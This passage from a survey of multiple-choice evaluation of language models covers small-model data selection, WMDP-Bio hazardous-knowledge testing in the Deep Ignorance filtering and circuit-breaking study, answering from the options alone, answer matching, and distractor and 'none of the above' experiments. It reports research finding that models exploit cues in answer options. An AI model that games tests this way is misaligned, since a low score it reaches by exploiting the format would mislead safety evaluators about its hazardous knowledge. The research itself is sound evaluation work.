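The order matches the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for correlation with computation. The comparison is rough because the ratings for the other two metrics are averages over four languages. In Norwegian alone, accuracy had the highest win rate among the larger models. So there is some evidence that renormalising weakens the signal from small models, and very little either way for larger ones.

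### Checking small models against larger ones

A stable ranking of small models is useful only if larger models trained on the same data rank in the same order. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 English corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated the training with three random starting points. They ranked the corpora by the 1-billion-parameter models' average cloze accuracy on the ten benchmarks of the OLMES standard, and treated that ranking as correct. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs for which smaller models gave the same order.

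Comparing models of 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs of 25 corpora, leaving about 60 wrong choices. Eight methods that extrapolate trends from several model sizes did no better, for the same computation, than ranking the corpora at one small size.

Magnusson and colleagues compared five scores for choosing training data from small models' results: accuracy, raw answer probability, renormalised probability, option mass, and the margin between the right answer and the strongest distractor. At most small sizes, raw answer probability and option mass predicted the better corpus at least as well as any other score. These two scores had a clear advantage on five of the ten benchmarks, and all five scores did about equally well on the rest. When the small models used more than about a tenth of the target model's computation, accuracy,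 renormalised probability and margin tended to predict better.

Accuracy has an advantage near the target because it is what Magnusson and colleagues were predicting. That can't be the whole explanation, since renormalised probability and margin improved in the same way. Comparing the correct answer with the distractors seems to become informative once models can tell the answers apart. This agrees with the Oslo results, where accuracy was a poor signal in small models and a much better one in larger models.

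The success of option mass is more surprising, because it adds up the probabilities of the right and wrong answers and so would be the same if the answer key were wrong. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high option mass shows that the model has seen text from the benchmark's domain. A corpus with a lot of science writing would make every answer to a science question more probable, including the wrong ones, and might also teach more science to a larger model trained on it.

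Some benchmarks are much easier to predict than others. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation, while BoolQ was almost useless until the models were nearly as large as the target. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain such differences with a ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] ÷ [standard deviation of a model's last scores / their mean]

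The ratio divides how far apart a benchmark places models trained on different corpora by how much one model's score fluctuates late in training. It predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither part alone did. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the better corpus more often than all 57 subjects did, so using more questions did not always help.

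Heineman and colleagues also replaced accuracy and similar metrics with the loss per byte on the right answer, which Bhagia and colleagues used for forecasting. Decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters rose from 74 to 95 per cent on HellaSwag and from 55 to 80 per cent on SocialIQA. These gains look larger than they are because their definition of decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so changing the metric also changes the ranking that the small models have to predict. A smooth score in small models may predict the same score in large models very well but be less useful for predicting which large model answers more questions correctly.

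Patel and colleagues still tried to predict accuracy. With their best statistic, they picked the better corpus in more than 85 per cent of pairs, using small models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. Ranking the small models by their own accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. However, they chose that statistic from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so it may do less well on a new collection of corpora.

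### A smooth score may measure the wrong thing

Qian and colleagues caution that a set-up can do well on all three of their quality measures and still test only a narrow ability, or miss differences between corpora that matter later. As a hypothetical example, the probability a model assigns to correctly spelled Norwegian would rise steadily in training, be far above chance and rank the models consistently, but it would not show which corpus models learned the most history from.

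Qian and colleagues found that taking a model's best score over several prompts gave higher non-randomness than taking the mean in 80 per cent of comparisons. However, they compared the best score with the chance level for a single prompt. The highest of several scores exceeds their average even if the model is guessing, so part of the increase in non-randomness reflects no gain in information.

Raw answer probability has a similar weakness. It depends on the exact wording of the answer as well as on the model's knowledge, so training on a corpus written in the benchmark's style will raise it. This can affect the choice of training text. On HellaSwag, for example, paraphrasing the answers reversed the order of two of Janeiro and colleagues' models. A developer could guard against this by checking whether the best-scoring corpus still scores best with paraphrased answers, and by looking at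 renormalised probability or accuracy once the models are large enough for those scores to be informative.

*DataDecide* provides better evidence of validity than stability alone does, because it compares each prediction with the results of an actual larger model. But that larger model has only 1 billion parameters, and its cloze accuracy is a proxy for what developers want. A corpus that teaches models to handle lettered questions might rank below another corpus on that measure but above it when models with 7 billion parameters are tested with letter scoring.

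The results for code and mathematics show that decision accuracy can depend heavily on how the larger models are scored. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the raw probability of correct programs, but still judged the larger models by whether their programs worked, decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose from almost useless to about 80 per cent. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change made almost no difference. Decision accuracy there passed 80 per cent only when the larger models were also judged by raw probability, and Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether that change of target can be justified.

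## Testing whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge

Developers who test a model for hazardous knowledge hope for a low score, but a model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it handles the test format badly. A developer who mistakes a problem with the format for missing knowledge might release a dangerous model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published a set of four-option questions for this purpose. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information or is closely related to it, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. This assumes that a model with the knowledge would show it on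 the test. They don't regard a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of a plan.

### How the Deep Ignorance study built its tests

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether removing text about hazardous biology from a model's training data prevents it from learning the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw unfiltered text. For another, a "strong filter" discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. For a third, a "weak filter" did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let about half through.

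They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserves it on harmless text. One version added latent adversarial training, in which the developers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and train it to resist.

WMDP-Bio had a weakness as a test of these models, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7 per cent right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 and OLMo 2 32B 50.1. Llama 3.3's training data ended before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly and called the remaining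 868 the robust subset.

If the three models' successes had been independent, they would have had about 179 right answers in common, so they must have relied on many of the same cues. Their overall scores imply that they got 34, 29 and 27 per cent of the 868 remaining questions right from the options alone. These scores are close to guessing partly because the removed questions were ones these models got right. A different model might still be able to use cues in the robust subset.

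For cloze scoring, O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify questions that need the full list of answer options, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. They dropped 197 such questions and left the other 1,076 unchanged. They corrected the scores for length.

### Which safeguard works best depends on the format

The table gives accuracy in per cent, and lower figures mean a more successful safeguard. All columns except the last use letter scoring. The circuit-breaking and cloze figures come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group EleutherAI released the models. That page also lists slightly different robust scores for the other models, such as 35.4 for the strong filter.

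| Model | All questions | Exploitable (405) | Robust (868) | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Circuit breaking | – | – | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | – | – | 27.4 | 24.4 |

Every safeguard lowered the score in both formats, so the conclusion that filtering works doesn't depend on the format. The filtered models also scored within two points of the unfiltered one on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, so a general inability to answer questions with lettered options probably doesn't explain their lower scores.

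It is less clear which safeguard works best. Plain circuit breaking does better than both filters on the robust questions but worse than both under cloze scoring. Its lead over the strong filter on the robust questions and its deficit under cloze scoring are each more than two standard errors, treating the scores as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain that reversal. Chance could easily explain the weak filter's two-point cloze lead over circuit breaking and the small differences between the two filters. Circuit breaking with adversarial training had the lowest robust score and tied with the strong filter under cloze scoring.

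Rescaling can't explain a reversal in accuracy. The two columns differ in questions as well as format, because at least 208 of the cloze questions must come from the exploitable set. Perhaps a list of four biological statements triggers circuit breaking more strongly than a question alone, or the filtered models use general biology to rule out options. The two subsets share at least 671 questions, and scoring every model both ways on these would show how much of the reversal comes from the format.

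Cloze scoring can miss differences that letter scoring detects, so the filtered models' guessing-level cloze scores may not mean they lack all knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma-3 4B, which scored 9 points higher than their unfiltered model on the robust questions but almost the same on cloze (36.2 against 36.3 per cent). Among the other open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 3 points higher than Tulu-3 8B on the robust questions and 3.5 points lower on cloze, though either gap could be due to chance.

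The filtered models' robust scores are therefore the more conservative evidence, and they remain 9 or 10 points above guessing. Some of that margin may be surviving knowledge, but all of it could come from cues in the options, since Llama 3.3 scored 34 per cent when given the same options without the questions.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the answer format made little difference. Under cloze scoring, filtered models scored around chance on the unwanted subject and generally matched the unfiltered models elsewhere. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, as it had in the study's other tests.

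### Practice with lettered questions

Filtering might have removed examples of biology exams along with the biology, leaving the filtered models less practised at the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that unequal practice explained the apparent lead of newer models on MMLU, so O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material, after removing any that their blocklist flagged.

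| Model | Robust score before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Weak filter | 33.9 | 35.8 |

Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model most likely scores lower because it lacks the knowledge. They attribute the small effect of practice to the models' original training, which included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data with many multiple-choice examples.

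This is good evidence that these two models don't differ in practice. It doesn't apply to the circuit-broken models, which are the ones that might contain knowledge they fail to express. The appendix covers only the weak filter, but the strong filter has a similar robust score, so there is little reason to expect a different result for it.

### What models do without the question

Models can also answer from the options alone on benchmarks other than WMDP-Bio. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag and tested four models on each. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than a rule that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5 per cent, for a Llama 2 model on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

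They used further prompts to look for the cause. To test for memorised answers, they gave the models the question but hid anything that would distinguish the options, for instance by printing the right answer four times. The models then did little better than the simple rule, so memorisation was probably not the main cause. Judging each option separately did not explain all of the accuracy on ARC and MMLU either, which suggests that the models compared the options with one another.

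A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write a question to fit the ARC options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the model chose the right answer and its question could be answered from the options. In 42 per cent of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. Choosing the right answer without seeing the question may therefore require real knowledge. For example, a model that knows some biology can guess both the question and the answer from the options "The heart pumps blood" and "The heart digests food".

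The strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 exploitable questions in WMDP-Bio by 24 points and the weak filter by 17, compared with about 9 on the robust questions. Filtering out biology should barely have affected the exploitable questions if answering them took no biology, so many of them probably did measure knowledge, at least in part. They may also have been easier, so that the unfiltered model had learned more of the answers and filtering had more to remove. In either case, the robust subset shows a smaller benefit from filtering than the full benchmark does, so O'Brien and colleagues did not make their method look better by using it.

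However, weak models' scores on the full benchmark are hard to interpret. A model that answered all 405 exploitable questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score 49 per cent, only 4 percentage points below the unfiltered model.

Later work found stronger cues in other benchmarks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right answer from the options alone:

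| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional distractors. Without the special training, the same model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. These figures show how much a model could exploit the options, but not how much models do so when they also see the question. But *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and that harder distractors did not reliably prevent this.

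### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose withholding the options. The model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model, the matcher, judges whether that answer means the same as the benchmark's correct answer. The matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because it is given the correct answer.

They measured how often each method gave the same verdict as a trusted grader, using Scott's π:

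π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For difficult mathematics problems, software can check the final answer without human judgement. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the software's verdicts, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for cloze scoring. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference answer and 0.98 with it.

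Two test formats can give similar average scores but disagree about which questions a model answered correctly. When the tested model had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting all the others, its accuracy was about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching. But this format's results on individual questions had an agreement of only 0.43 with the trusted verdicts.

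For subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, Chandak and colleagues graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that had a single right answer and made sense without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did, while multiple-choice results agreed with the human grader much less.

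Rankings also changed when models had to write their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The changes show that picking an answer from a list and producing one are partly different skills, so a model can rank higher at one than at the other.

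Multiple choice tends to overestimate what a model knows, which is partly an advantage when a test is meant to show that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. In the mathematics comparison, 85 per cent of the format's errors gave the model credit for a problem that it couldn't solve unaided. If a model that handles answer letters well still can't pick the right answer from four, it is unlikely to produce that answer without the options. This advantage doesn't extend to comparisons between safeguards, because one safeguard may affect the model's use of cues in the options more than another.

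### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple choice is cheap and reproducible, and it needs no grader. An evaluator with the model's weights can compute the probabilities of the four answer letters from a single prompt, and another laboratory can repeat the calculation exactly. But Chandak and colleagues found that, across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options. Their comparison covers models that write out their reasoning, whereas reading the probabilities of four letters requires no written reply.

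They also address concerns about reproducibility, noting that evaluators can now use matchers with published weights and settings that remove randomness, and that changing the matcher hardly altered the rankings. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones, to flag as suspicious any model that does well only with the matcher.

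Written answers would also have been a poor test of the Deep Ignorance models. EleutherAI warns that these models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, and recommends structured benchmarks for them. Those problems could have lowered the models' scores on written answers, which would have looked like successful filtering. Even so, the conference version of the study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), lists its reliance on multiple-choice questions as a limitation. If a model can write usable answers, evaluators can run both kinds of test. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) does this for WMDP-Bio, with multiple choice as the primary measure.

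Developers still use the benchmark in safety assessments. The November *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores the 408 chemistry questions by the likelihood of the four options. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores of 78 per cent for Code World Model and 83 to 86 per cent for three other open models. A model couldn't score that high by exploiting the 405 questions and guessing on the rest. Scores at that level are no longer evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, so the reassurance depends on the model having no more of it than models that are already available.

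## Adding distractors and removing the right answer

A score on a four-option test depends on the three wrong answers as well as the right one. Several recent experiments kept the questions but changed the answer options. Some added distractors, and others replaced the right answer with "none of the above".

### From one distractor to four

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of distractors in medical questions. They used MedQA (from the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (from Indian entrance exams) and real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. For each question, they kept the right answer and randomly drew one to three of the original distractors (up to four on MedQA). They tested 15 open models on 1,200 questions from each set and two OpenAI models on 400. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on MedQA when they answered without written reasoning.

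| Model | One distractor | Two | Three | Four | Corrected, one | Corrected, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77.3 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 80.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 61.8 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 79.0 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Part of each drop comes from luck. Blind guessing gets half of the two-option questions right but only a fifth of the five-option ones. The last two columns apply the usual correction for guessing, where A is accuracy and n is the number of options, including the right one:

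corrected score = (A − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For Llama-3.1 8B this gives (0.773 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.55 with one distractor and (0.568 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.46 with four. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. If Llama-3.1 8B had known 55 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest evenly, it would have scored 64 per cent with four distractors, but it scored 57. So of the 20.5 percentage points it lost, about 13.6 come from the lower odds of a lucky guess, and the other 6.9 from the model choosing distractors more often than it would have by guessing evenly.

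Guo and colleagues write that models become "increasingly lost" as options accumulate, which suggests that the longer list itself disturbs them. The MedQA accuracies don't require that. Suppose that Llama-3.1 8B has a fixed ranking of the five options on each question, and that the length of the list has no effect on it. The four accuracies then imply how often distractors outrank the right answer:

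| Distractors ranked above the right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| One | 21% |
| Two | 5% |
| Three | 8% |
| All four | 9% |

These shares reproduce all four accuracies. For questions in the second row, a single randomly drawn distractor has a three in four chance of being harmless, so the model usually gets a two-option version right. When all four distractors are listed, the harmful one is always included. The shares are imprecise, particularly in the middle rows, but a chooser unaffected by the length of the list can clearly produce a decline like this one.

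### Whether models change places

Qwen-3 14B leads Gemma-3 27B by 1.3 points with one distractor and trails it by 2.8 with four. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points with one distractor and 2.0 with four, so either lead could be due to chance.

The swing is larger on the *JAMA* cases. With one distractor, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 72.7 per cent and Gemma-3 12B scored 71.9, but with three distractors Gemma led by 54.8 to 49.6. Gemma's lead is about two and a half standard errors. Qwen's earlier lead is less than half a standard error, so the two models may have been level with one distractor. Seventeen models form 136 pairs on each of the three question sets, and some closely matched pairs will switch order by chance. The results are weak evidence that changing the number of distractors between one and four can reverse the ranking of two models,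 but they show that the size of a lead can depend on that number.

### One to nine wrong options on MMLU-Pro

*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of distractors from one to nine in 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has up to nine per question.

| Model | One wrong option | Nine wrong options | Corrected, one | Corrected, nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.0 | 71.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
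| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.7 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 96.7 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100.0 | 97.3 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 98.3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Ling and colleagues conclude that recent models are robust to extra options but that the older GPT-3.5-turbo is not. However, GPT-3.5-turbo's score does not fall once it is corrected for guessing. Its raw score fell by almost exactly the amount expected from a model that could answer 68 per cent of the questions without guessing and guessed on the rest.

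The newer models' scores are too high to reveal much about resistance, because a model near 100 per cent makes almost no errors. The scores are also hard to believe, since Llama-3.1 8B gets 95 per cent here with ten options but only 80 per cent on a set of ordinary four-option MMLU questions in a separate study of "none of the above". Either these 300 questions were unusually easy or something in the prompts gave the answers away.

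### One hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave models a list of Korean sentences and asked them to find the only one with a spelling or spacing error. They wrote 30 sentences with errors and used the same 30 in lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 sentences. For each of the 30 at each list length, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and shuffling the order every time.

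The distractors were sentences that three Korean spell-checkers had all accepted. Lee and Son graded them by features such as length and number of clauses, and put the simpler half in an "easy" pool and all of them in a "full" pool. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 85.7 |
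| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

Luck explains very little of this. Corrected for guessing, HyperCLOVAX-Think falls from 0.90 to 0.20 on the full pool.

Four pairs of models change places when the number of options rises from 4 to 100. On the easy pool, EXAONE-4.0 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash, HyperCLOVAX-Think and A.X-4.0 with 4 options but trails all three with 100, A.X-4.0 by 24 points. HyperCLOVAX-Think leads A.X-4.0 on both pools with 4 options and trails it on both with 100, by 35 points on the full pool. Each figure is an average over 30,000 trials, so the reversals are real for these 30 sentences, but other sentences might give different results. With 100 options, Lee and Son's confidence intervals across sentences separate A.X-4.0 from EXAONE-4.0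 on the easy pool and from HyperCLOVAX-Think on the full pool. With 4 options, A.X-4.0's interval includes the other model's score in both cases. A.X-4.0's two leads with 100 options would therefore probably hold for new sentences, but its deficits with 4 options might not.

Longer lists of options also make prompts longer, so Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text to see whether length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy changed little for the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but HyperCLOVAX-Think lost up to 48 points on the easy pool when the padding was in English. Long or unfamiliar context may explain part of HyperCLOVAX-Think's decline, although Lee and Son attribute the general pattern to the difficulty of comparing many similar candidates.

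A fixed ranking of the sentences could also produce steep declines. Suppose each correct sentence has a 1 per cent chance of looking more suspicious to the model than the sentence with the error. The model would then be right 97 per cent of the time with 3 distractors (0.99³), but only 37 per cent of the time with 99 (0.99⁹⁹).

With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten about 63 per cent of the time and EXAONE-4.0 about 41 per cent, although about a tenth of the right answers were in those positions. A fixed ranking of the sentences can't produce this preference for the top of the list. The two models' choices depended heavily on a sentence's position, so their low scores partly reflect a tendency to choose early options and not only an inability to spot the error.

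### Why the distractors matter more than their number

The three experiments used different kinds of distractors, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much extra options lower scores. Medical examiners write wrong answers to tempt people with partial knowledge, so each added one may mislead a model that the others did not. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors in MMLU-Pro, and in the 300-question sample they were chosen hardly more often than they would have been by guessing. In the Korean task, every distractor is another sentence to check, so a small error rate per sentence leads to a large overall error rate across 99 distractors.

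In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced every distractor with the name of an unrelated city but kept the number of options at four. They tested three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 60.2 to 98.6 per cent on MMLU, from 73.3 to 98.5 on HellaSwag, from 83.4 to 99.1 on CommonsenseQA and from 91.4 to 99.7 on ARC.

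Guessing would score 25 per cent both before and after the three wrong options were replaced with cities, so the correction for guessing can't account for a gain of 38 points on MMLU. The gain also doesn't show that the models knew the answers all along, because a model needs only to pick the option that fits the topic when the other three are cities. Half of the 30 questions that still caused errors had the form "all of these except". A city is also a correct answer to such a question, so the replacement had created several right answers.

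### What the choice of a wrong answer reveals

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, measured what this discards, using 189 models released between 2019 and May 2026 and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability that each model gave to every option label and fitted an extended version of a formula that R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for human tests:

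P(option k | θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, cₖ is how attractive option k is at average ability, and aₖ is how that attractiveness changes as ability rises. In one science question the right answer is "the Sun", and "Saturn" attracts models with partial knowledge. Knowing that a model picked Saturn therefore tells us more about its ability than knowing only that it answered wrongly. Fei and colleagues added terms for a model's general confidence, its bias toward particular answer positions and its response patterns on questions that are too hard for it.

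They expressed the gain in Fisher information, which measures how precisely θ can be estimated from an answer. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred added, on average, 101 per cent to the information from right-or-wrong scoring alone. For models held out of the fitting, ability estimates from wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.94 with estimates from the full data, slightly below the 0.98 for right-or-wrong scoring.

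With more than 30,000 questions, ordinary scoring ranks models nearly as well as the full data does, but the extra information helps more when a test is short. Using only 41 well-chosen questions, Fei and colleagues produced a ranking that correlated with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.85.

The result suggests how an added distractor could reverse the order of two models' scores without changing how either model ranks the original options. If the distractor mainly attracts models of medium ability, it lowers their scores and barely affects weaker models, which were already choosing wrong answers. Fei and colleagues didn't add or remove options to test this. Bock's formula has the same form as Luce's rule, but its good fit to fixed lists is not evidence that a model keeps the same odds between two options when the list changes.

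### "None of the above"

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to MMLU questions with "None of the above". In a second version, they kept the right answer and replaced a randomly chosen distractor with the phrase. They tested 28 models, which reasoned in writing before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original list | The phrase is right | The phrase is wrong |
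|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.9 | 40.5 | 66.1 |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

The drop from 63.2 to 28.5 per cent in the paper's conclusion is for a single model, a version of Llama 3 8B that Tam and colleagues had trained further on questions without the phrase. The average across all 28 models fell by a similar amount.

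Some questions don't suit replacing the right answer with "None of the above". If a question asks for the stage that an unborn animal has reached and the list no longer contains "a fetus", then "an embryo" is arguably the best remaining answer. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o select suitable questions, but it agreed with human judges on only 72 per cent of a sample of 200. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions where "None of the above" was not clearly right. The loss was much smaller in college mathematics than in business ethics, probably because a model can calculate a number first and then find that it is not among the options.

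Claude 3 Haiku leads Qwen2.5-3B by 4 points on the original options, but Qwen leads by 20 when the phrase is the right answer. This time the leads are too large to be sampling error, because the test has thousands of questions. However, when the phrase is a wrong option, Qwen loses 10 points and Haiku only 4. Qwen appears to choose the phrase more readily in general, so its 20-point lead overstates how much better it is at noticing a missing answer.

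Training also had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. When Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples that included the phrase, its accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent on questions where the phrase was the right answer and fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent where it was wrong. The gain is larger than the loss, so the model learned more than just to choose the phrase more often.

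People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score was 61 per cent on ordinary questions and 42 per cent when "none of the above" was the answer. The students' scores fell by about a third and the 28 models' by about half, though the questions were different. Education researchers also worry that students can earn the mark by ruling out the listed answers without knowing the right one.

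### Results for a newer model

In 2026, Guo and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their medical questions, telling the models to choose "None of the above" after ruling out every other option. The models included GPT-5.2, the leading model at the time. The figures below are for *JAMA* cases with three distractors.

| Model | Chose the right answer when present | Chose "None of the above" when it was absent |
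|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.3 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 24.4 | 24.0 |

GPT-5.2 still picked a wrong treatment or test in about half of the cases that had no right answer. It did better on MedQA, where it chose "None of the above" 65 per cent of the time when the other options were four distractors.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two columns the "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size. This trend is partly an artefact of weak models' low scores. Llama-3.2 1B has almost no deficit because it scores at guessing level in both columns. GPT-5.2 has a smaller deficit than GPT-4o. It also has the highest abstention rate on these cases, although Guo and colleagues write that it abstains least.

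The wording of the escape option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose the option in 25 per cent of the same cases when it read "I don't know" and in 20 per cent when it read "I need assistance". The three phrases are not quite functionally equivalent, although Guo and colleagues treat them as if they were. A model that has correctly ruled out every listed option does know something, and "I don't know" would be an odd way to report it.

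### Picking the least wrong option

One explanation for all these drops is that models compare the listed answers and pick the best, even if it is wrong. Ling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Góral and Wiśnios in which models often picked an answer when every option was incorrect. In their own test, Ling and colleagues removed the right answer from 150 questions. GPT-4o recognised that no option was correct in 29 per cent of them when the prompt described that possibility, and in only 5 per cent when the prompt was vague. The lower figure partly measures how the model interprets the task, since a model that picks an option may be following the instruction to choose one.

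Song and Park's results are harder to attribute to a vague task, because their options still included a correct choice. They replaced the right answer with "No Answer", which became the correct choice, and the three small models' average accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.2 to 17.1 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the models must have favoured the remaining distractors over "No Answer". On the other three benchmarks, accuracy was between 32 and 41 per cent.

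These results fit the least-wrong explanation, but they would also fit if models simply tended to avoid the phrase. Tam and colleagues found that the wording affects accuracy. Llama 8B was right 32 per cent of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 13 per cent when it read "Answer not found". An evaluator could separate the two explanations by removing a model's first choice and checking whether it then picks the distractor it had ranked second.

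### Why cloze scoring cannot use the phrase

In cloze scoring, each option is scored without the others in the prompt, so "none of the above" gets the same score whatever the list contains. If the options for the question about the capital of Australia are Sydney, Perth, Hobart and "none of the above", the last option is right, but it becomes wrong when Canberra replaces Perth. Since an option's score is the same in both lists, the method can answer both versions correctly only if "none of the above" happens to score above all three wrong cities and below Canberra. Length normalisation and PMI scoring don't help, because they too score the phrase without reference to the list.

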